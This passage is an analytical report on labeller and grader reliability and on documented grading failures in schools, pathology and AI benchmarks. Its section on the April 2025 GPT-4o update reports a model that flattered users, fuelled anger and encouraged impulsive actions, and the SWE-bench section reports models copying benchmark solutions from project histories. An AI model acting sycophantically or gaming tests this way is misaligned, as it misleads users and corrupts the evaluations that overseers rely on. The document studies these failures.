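The video labellers agreed poorly with each other, yet their pooled labels were stable. *BRIGHTER* (2025) gives the reason: pooled labels become more reliable as the number of labels per item grows, while agreement between individual labellers does not. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how closely two campaigns should match if their labellers come from the same unchanged population:

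Expected correlation = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

Here n is the number of labels per item, which was 15 in the video campaigns. With an alpha of 0.40, the expected correlation is 0.91. Inel and colleagues found about 0.90, so there is no sign that the ranking of concepts changed over the months between campaigns. Severity could still have changed, since a rank correlation doesn't measure it.

The word pairs gave a different result. With 13 labels per pair and an alpha of about 0.55, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.94 between campaigns. The two later campaigns correlate at 0.95, but each correlates less well with the campaign from 20 years before. For example, "Maradona" and "football" received a much lower similarity score in the later campaigns. The labellers and the platform had also changed, so time may not be the only cause. Still, anyone who used the original scores as anchors today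 might conclude that labellers had drifted when they were reporting their own associations correctly.

The weekly campaigns show that agreement can change without any individual labeller drifting. Alpha on the product reviews was 0.41, 0.33, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.36 in successive weeks, although nobody took part twice. A manager tracking alpha might have ordered retraining in the fourth week, when it had fallen by half, but it rose again the next week. There were only 20 reviews and 20 tweets, which also weakens the stability result, because the majority labels would still be related if several of them had changed.

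Agreement on the faces varied with where the labellers came from. Alpha was 0.50 for labellers in Budapest, about 0.25 for those in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.13 for an international group. Weak correlations between the groups are partly to be expected with only two labels per video, but Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, who published the data in 2021, also found that the emotions labellers agreed on most differed between the three cities. Inel and colleagues recommend recruiting separate pools of similar people and comparing the results.

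### Correcting for harsh labellers and middle scores

A developer can't retrain labellers who have left, but can still adjust their scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did this with a Rasch model:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

The left side is again the log of the odds of score k rather than the score below it. On the right, θₙ is the quality of output n, δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, and ρⱼ is the severity of labeller j. The last term, τⱼₖ, is the extra difficulty of getting score k from labeller j, which lets the model represent a labeller who overuses middle scores. Suppose an output on a three-point scale has a quality of 2, and the criterion's difficulty and the labeller's severity are both average, at zero. If τⱼₖ for the top score is 1, the odds favour the top score over the middle one by 73 to 27. If it is 3, the odds reverse, even though the labeller is no harsher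 on average.

They applied the model to data that OpenAI had collected while training systems to summarise text. Fifteen trained labellers gave 6,312 ratings to summaries of 639 news articles, scoring coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, followed by a system trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two systems trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received ratings from an unusually severe labeller who also favoured middle scores. If the correction is right, anyone who chose the system with the highest raw average would have chosen the wrong one.

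The correction is doubtful, however. Part of the change in ranking already appeared in a simpler model with no terms for labellers, so harsh labellers can't explain all of it. More importantly, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each of the 19 systems and estimated each labeller's severity anew for each one. Because a Rasch model can't separate better work from harsher grading when both change together, each fit needs its own zero point. If that point is the labellers' average severity, the results aren't adjusted for some systems having harsher labellers than others. A single model of all the systems would have put them on one scale, but the researchers couldn't estimate it, and they describe no other link between the separate fits.

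Their data also had limited overlap, since many summaries had only one labeller and just 371 had two or more. When two groups of labellers score entirely separate outputs, a difference in their average scores could come from either the labellers or the outputs. The researchers recommend three to five labellers per output, with some outputs shared between groups. They rightly call their results a proof of concept. Even with enough overlap, the model couldn't correct a leniency that all 15 labellers shared. Most of them gave many 7s, and we can't tell from the scores whether the summaries deserved them.

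### Criteria that change during grading

Labellers can also revise the standard itself as they work. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners who had built products with language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects the user's grades and builds automatic checks to match those grades. Most graded an AI system's attempts to extract well-known names from 100 tweets.

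Grading led participants to change their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two people began by rejecting any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them twice graded an answer as bad despite no longer thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

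Such changes may be improvements. A person who has seen 50 answers knows more about what can go wrong than one who has seen none, and one participant who graded before choosing criteria found rules that were missing from the prompt. But accepting "most" instead of "all" could also mean lowering the standard to fit what the system can do. The grades don't show which has happened, so it is equally risky to recalibrate a grader to its original standard and to accept every revision.

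Shankar and colleagues suggest that users may have to grade again whenever the criteria or the outputs change, as teachers do when they amend a rubric halfway through a pile of homework. They doubt that criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to the outputs, but a study of nine people in short sessions can't establish that. Later work reports similar behaviour. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts made their criteria more descriptive while reviewing a rubric, then disagreed with some of the AI grader's rankings when they saw them beside the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool, Attune, that derives criteria from the outputs instead of asking for them in advance.

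### Which disagreements are errors?

If 100 labellers split 60 to 40 on whether a joke is offensive, they might all have firm views and give the same answers next month, or they might all be unsure and each say "offensive" with a probability of 60 percent. In both cases, two labellers picked at random agree about 52 percent of the time, and the majority label is the same. Researchers can tell the cases apart only by asking the same labellers again, who would repeat their own earlier answers 100 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent of the time in the second.

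The same reasoning can roughly divide the disagreement in real data into two parts. If each labeller has a fixed probability of giving each label to an item, the rate at which labellers disagree with each other equals the average rate at which they disagree with themselves when labelling the same item twice, plus the variation in those probabilities between people. In the four tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues tested, labellers disagreed with each other on 33.3 percent of items and with themselves on 25.8 percent. By this estimate, about three quarters of the disagreement came from inconsistency within people, and the remaining 7.5 percentage points came from lasting differences between them.

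The gap was largest for the question of whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider objective. Questions about offence and sentiment, where one would expect differences of opinion, had much smaller gaps. Abercrombie and colleagues also asked two experts to classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts hardly agreed on some tasks, and their categories didn't explain the labellers' behaviour. One therefore can't tell from the topic alone whether a disagreement is a matter of opinion.

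Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect any opinion. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 involved no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a misunderstanding of the task and one a genuine view. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency.

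In PluriHarms, people rated the harm in prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Ratings differed by no more than 15 points in about 71 percent of 281 comparisons, but by more than 30 points in 17 percent. Clearer wording or more practice might reduce this inconsistency, which does not reflect a minority view that should be preserved.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of labellers rated harm 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also give similar ratings on repeats, so removing inconsistent labellers may partly select for harsh ones. Without a reference standard, we can't tell whether the new verdicts are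 more accurate or just stricter.

A labeller can be consistent without being right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could repeat their ratings perfectly. Explaining which meaning the developer intends should remove the disagreement, so recalibration makes sense when the developer has a standard to enforce. But if the developer wants to learn what different users find helpful, the same explanation would remove the differences they are trying to measure. In that case, it is better to keep each person's labels and correct only the contradictions within them.

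### Does recalibrating labellers help?

There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of how often labellers should recalibrate, and none of the studies above tests refresher training for people who label preferences. The closest study is *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people, some of them psychologists or communication experts, marked 20 techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the fourth. After the first round, the researchers held a calibration session to answer questions, but didn't discuss any particular text.

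The labellers became faster and more confident, but agreement between them hardly changed, with alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327. Their agreement with their own first labels was 0.442. They assigned almost the same number of labels both times, 1,821 and 1,816, but on average only 65 percent of the labels for a technique were unchanged. Use of one technique's label rose by 46 percent and use of another's fell by 25 percent, which a check of the totals would have missed.

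Markiewicz and colleagues think the later labels were better, partly because a language model matched the main set of labels more closely when its examples came from the second round. With 30 examples in its prompt, the model scored 0.536 using second-round examples and 0.521 using first-round ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But the same 25 people had labelled the main set after the calibration session. The second-round examples may have produced a closer match only because they followed the same later standard, whether or not that standard was more accurate.

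A similar doubt applies to *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which two labellers rescored some texts for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either labeller's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. They had evidently moved towards a common standard, but some of that convergence was automatic, because the texts included many on which they had strongly disagreed, and large chance differences tend not to repeat.

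Showing labellers their past choices in feedback sessions may be less useful than it sounds, because a labeller might defend an old label without remembering, or ever having had, a reason for it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people who had chosen between AI answers did not notice when researchers swapped their choices.

In a proper test, a random half of the labellers would get the calibration session, and some items would have settled answers. The test would also need more than 25 labellers. Judging by how much self-agreement varied among these 25, two groups of 12 or 13 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in alpha only if the difference was at least about 0.14, which is larger than the gap between the experts and the other labellers.

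## Documented failures

Nobody has run that test, but some public accounts of grading failures are detailed enough to consider whether recalibration would have helped. Most of these failures happened because someone had changed the standard, added a misleading signal or written a wrong answer key, not because the graders had drifted.

### A tougher standard in Florida

Florida scored its pupils' writing test on a six-point scale. In May 2011 the State Board of Education approved tougher scoring guidelines, which gave grammar and punctuation more weight, as Education Week (2012) reported. Big Education Ape's *Florida Board of Education calls emergency meeting as FCAT writing scores tank* (2012), a repost of a newspaper article, gives the preliminary results a year later:

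| | Scored 4 or higher in 2011 | Scored 4 or higher in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 81% | 27% |
| Eighth grade | 82% | 33% |
| Tenth grade | 80% | 38% |

At an emergency session on 15 May 2012, Florida's state board of education voted unanimously to lower the passing score on the state writing tests from 4.0 to 3.0 (Ujifusa, 2012, *Florida Writing Tests Set Off Alarms; State Board Sets New Cut Score*). Education commissioner Gerard Robinson admitted to Sunshine State News (2012) that "several things slipped through" and that his department should have communicated the changes much more strongly.

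There is no sign that the graders had drifted. They seem to have applied the new guidelines as instructed, and recalibration would only have made them apply the tougher standard more consistently.

Two other changes make it hard to tell how much of the fall came from the guidelines. Florida had gone back to two graders per essay after using one to save money, and it had added lower-performing pupils to the test. A second grader can lower the pass rate even if nobody becomes stricter. If passing takes a 4 and each grader is equally likely to give a borderline essay a 3 or a 4, half of such essays pass with one grader. If two graders' scores are averaged, an essay needs a 4 from both, and only a quarter pass.

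According to Sunshine State News, the department argued that the board "did not have, and could not have had, impact data" when it set the 4.0 threshold. That may have been true at the time. But the department presumably still had the 2011 essays, and graders could have rescored some of them under the new rules before the 2012 test. If 27 percent of the 2011 fourth-grade essays passed under those rules, a random sample of 100 would have given the new pass rate to within about 9 percentage points, precise enough to reveal a fall of that size. The sample would not have shown the effect of the additional pupils.

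Lowering the cutoff score let more pupils pass, but it couldn't restore the old ranking, because the new guidelines had changed the weights of the criteria.

### Cancer grades that rose over a decade

Pathologists judge how aggressive a prostate cancer is from the patterns in a tissue sample. They score the most common pattern from 1 to 5, score the rest of the tissue the same way, and add the two numbers to get a Gleason score between 2 and 10.

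Peter Albertsen and colleagues (2005) had biopsy slides from 1990 to 1992 rescored about a decade later. The pathologists didn't know the original scores, according to UConn Health. They scored 55 percent of the samples higher and 14 percent lower, and the average rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Random inconsistency alone would probably have lowered scores about as often as it raised them. Albertsen noted that pathologists had almost stopped using pattern score 1 and rarely used 2, which raises totals.

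A rise like this makes survival look better even if no patient lives longer. In the following invented example, 40 men with an intermediate risk of death move from the low-grade group to the high-grade group:

| | Low-grade group | High-grade group | All 200 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grading | 100 men, 9% die | 100 men, 30% die | 19.5% die |
| New grading | 60 men, 5% die | 140 men, 26% die | 19.5% die |

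The 40 men had a 15 percent risk of death, which was above average for the group they left and below average for the group they joined, so moving them lowered the death rate in both. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that migrants raised the average intelligence of two states by moving from one to the other.

Albertsen and colleagues calculated death rates from prostate cancer, adjusted for the mix of Gleason scores. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the original scores and 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent improvement of 28 percent among the same men. A hospital that compared its current patients with records from 1990, grade by grade, could easily have credited its treatments with a gain of that size.

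Routine checks of pathologists against their colleagues would have missed the rise in scores, since most of the profession seems to have shifted together. Checks against old slides with their original scores would have revealed it. It is less clear whether anyone should then have retrained pathologists to the 1990 standard, because the newer grading might predict the course of the disease better. Rescoring the old slides avoids that choice by putting both periods on the current standard. The measured rise of 0.85 points also depends on how severely the people rescoring the slides grade, so it is not a pure estimate of how far the profession moved.

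### Automated essay scores in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025 an automated system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays from the MCAS, the Massachusetts school tests. The state's education department blamed a temporary technical issue, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The department also said the error affected one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

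According to Briefly's summary of that article, a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while the department was letting districts query preliminary results. Two essays appeared to be off by one and two points, and a third had received 0 out of 7 when it deserved a 6. Cognia, the testing contractor, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others. The department said the issue was resolved in early August, and it describes the query period as one of its normal accuracy checks.

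The check worked only because a teacher read the essays. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang objects that people look at only 10 percent of the essays. If those were a random sample, people would have read about 140 of the essays with faulty scores, enough to reveal the fault if someone investigated every large disagreement, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person. But 140 essays are far too few to affect a summary measure. Even if every faulty score was three points too low, the statewide average would have fallen by less than 0.006 points.

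Recalibrating the system would not have prevented a temporary fault. Rescoring anchor items might have detected it, but if the fault struck essays at random, a set of 200 anchors would have had a 31 percent chance of including an affected score. If the fault was confined to a few hours, anchors scored at any other time would have looked normal.

Texas's automated grader has drawn complaints, but nobody has confirmed an error. The state began using it for written answers in December 2023. Developers trained it on 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. Superintendents then complained that far more pupils were getting zeros. The head of the Lewisville district told reporters of a dramatic increase, according to the Dallas Observer.

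The Texas Education Agency replied that it had seen no evidence of a grading problem and attributed the zeros to a new rubric. It offered to rescore any answer that a district thought was wrong. The agency also sends at least 25 percent of responses to human scorers and uses their scores to monitor the engine. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres for schools, says the zeros were correct scores for answers that were off-topic or didn't address the question.

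The agency's own slides show that the rubric and the engine arrived at different times, with the Texas Education Agency dating the redesigned test from spring 2023. This gives three possible comparisons:

| Comparison | Rubric | Scoring | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 and spring 2024 | Changed | Changed | Similar |
| Spring 2023 and December 2023 | Same | Changed | Different |
| Spring 2023 and spring 2024 | Same | Changed | Similar |

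The agency can fairly object to the use of December results because many pupils who take the test in autumn are retaking it after failing. Texas AFT, a teachers' union critical of the engine, acknowledges this. But the new rubric can't easily explain a rise in zeros between spring 2023 and spring 2024, because it applied in both years. The questions may have become harder, or pupils may have written worse answers. The most direct test of the engine would be to run it on answers that people scored in spring 2023 and count the zeros.

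ESC Region 13 cites adjacent agreement as evidence that the engine was functioning as expected. This measure is nearly useless for the dispute, because an engine that gave 0 to every answer worth 1 would still be within one point each time. A more useful figure is the share of answers scored 0 by the engine that received at least one point from a human scorer who hadn't seen the engine's score.

Texas later corrected some scores, which raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. Content experts had found the errors in an annual review of very short typed answers. The state education agency told The Texas Tribune that the automated scoring engine had scored none of those answers.

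### A new training signal for ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

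OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several reward signals together determine which replies the model learns to give during training. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

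An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A candid reply gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0 from user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 0.4 and 1.0. The total reward depends on how much weight the primary signal has:

| Weight of the primary signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Suppose the weight starts at 80 percent and two separate changes each reduce it by ten percentage points. Training still favours the candid reply after either change alone, but starts to favour flattery after both.

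OpenAI had several chances to catch this. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will push the model toward flattery, and the more flattering model will then get better ratings in the trial.

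The only warning came from some of the expert human testers who talk to each new model before its release, who felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight.

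Here, updating the training signal with fresh human judgments probably helped cause the failure. This is consistent with the experiments in which fresh labels improved reward models, because those labels came from a fixed gold model or from paid workers comparing answers side by side. Users who give a thumbs up or down may instead be reacting to how a reply makes them feel. The failure also differs from ordinary over-optimisation because OpenAI had changed the reward itself. OpenAI hasn't published a measure of how much more sycophantic the model became or tested how much each change contributed, so its explanation is informed but unproven.

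### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI models. A program grades each answer by comparing it with a stored one. This grader doesn't drift, but its accuracy depends on whether the stored answers are right and match the questions.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, when the test launched, that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked these findings, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

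Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 5 and 42 percent. If 42 percent of the original problems had errors that reviewers could recognise, even a sample of 20 would have had only about a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing no more than one flawed problem. The collection has grown since 2024 and the later problems may have been worse, but the early reviewers probably also missed many errors, which is understandable when a single problem can take a specialist days to solve.

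The errors greatly understated what AI models could do. GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from OpenAI, took the test before and after the correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results that work out at about 50 percent on the three easier tiers and 38 percent on the hardest. Mikhail Doroshenko, who lists benchmark results in a newsletter, gives the corrected scores. If each faulty problem always cost the model a point, its old score should equal its corrected score multiplied by the share of problems that had been sound:

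| | Sound problems in the old version | Corrected score | Predicted old score | Actual old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 57% | 82% | 47% | 50% |
| Tier 4 | 62% | 59% | 36% | 38% |

The predictions are close, so the faulty problems can explain nearly all of the change. With those problems in the test, even a perfect mathematician would have scored little more than 57 percent on the easier tiers, and a developer could have mistaken a model near that ceiling for one that had stopped improving. The faulty problems affected the order of the models less, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the new rankings as similar, with higher scores across the board.

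OpenAI found a comparable problem in programming benchmarks. In February 2026, it stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In July, it withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. In each task, a model must change some software, and hidden tests are used to check whether the change works.

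OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken, or 27 percent of all tasks in the evaluation. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34 percent. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent, which could be too low because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

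The errors in the coding benchmark affected scores in both directions, unlike those in FrontierMath. Some hidden tests rejected working solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The best score had risen from 23 to 80 percent in eight months. With roughly 30 percent of tasks broken, no model could have scored much above 70 percent if all of those tasks had rejected good solutions, so the leading model must have passed about a third of them. Weak tests could explain many of those passes, since the engineers judged them the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks. Copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another company, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions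 from the projects' change histories.

Recalibration can't repair faults like these, and it can spread them to graders that were accurate. Suppose a programme checks three pass-or-fail graders against 100 anchor items, and the reference score is wrong for 30 of them:

| Grader | Agreement with the faulty key | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70% | 100% |
| Right on 80% of items, whether or not the key is | 62% | 80% |
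| Has learned the key, errors included | 100% | 70% |

The least accurate of the three graders agrees perfectly with the key. A programme that required 80 percent agreement would dismiss the other two, or retrain them until they made the same mistakes as the key. More frequent checks would make this happen sooner, and adding anchors from the same source would only measure agreement with the flawed key more precisely. If the programme then used the remaining grader's scores to set the key for new anchors, the same kind of error would carry over to them.

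Reviewers can find errors in an answer key by looking at individual items instead of totals. When a grader with a good record disagrees with the key, either could be wrong. An early example was a public Epoch AI problem with a mistake in its wording. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models correctly answered the question as written, but their answers didn't match the stored one. Someone who read those "wrong" answers and reworked the problem could have found the mistake. ETS's reviews of anchor items that many graders miss can also find such mistakes, provided that the reviewer solves or scores the item afresh before seeing the key.

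### The cases by cause

| Case | Main cause | What routine recalibration would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Florida writing test | The board changed the standard | Enforced the new standard |
| Prostate biopsies | Pathologists' shared standard rose | Nothing, unless it used old slides with their original scores |
| Massachusetts essays | A temporary technical fault | Probably nothing |
| GPT-4o update | A new training signal outweighed a better one | Adding the new signal was itself a form of recalibration |
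| FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro | Faulty reference standards | Trained graders to repeat the errors |

Texas isn't in the table because its dispute remains unresolved. None of these cases involves a single grader who slowly became harsher, which is the problem calibration sets and seeded items address best. They also don't include a grader whose scores collapsed onto one value, as the new Mistral model's did in Zhang and Yang's experiment.

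Published failures are not a random sample, so they can't show how often grading goes wrong or how often recalibration prevents it. A programme that retrains a drifting examiner in time has no failure to report. Errors are also much more likely to become public when they hurt someone who can see the work. A teacher will query a 0 that should have been a 6, but few people query the reverse error. If parents and teachers challenged one harsh error in 20 and one lenient error in 1,000, equal numbers of both would produce 50 times as many complaints about harshness.
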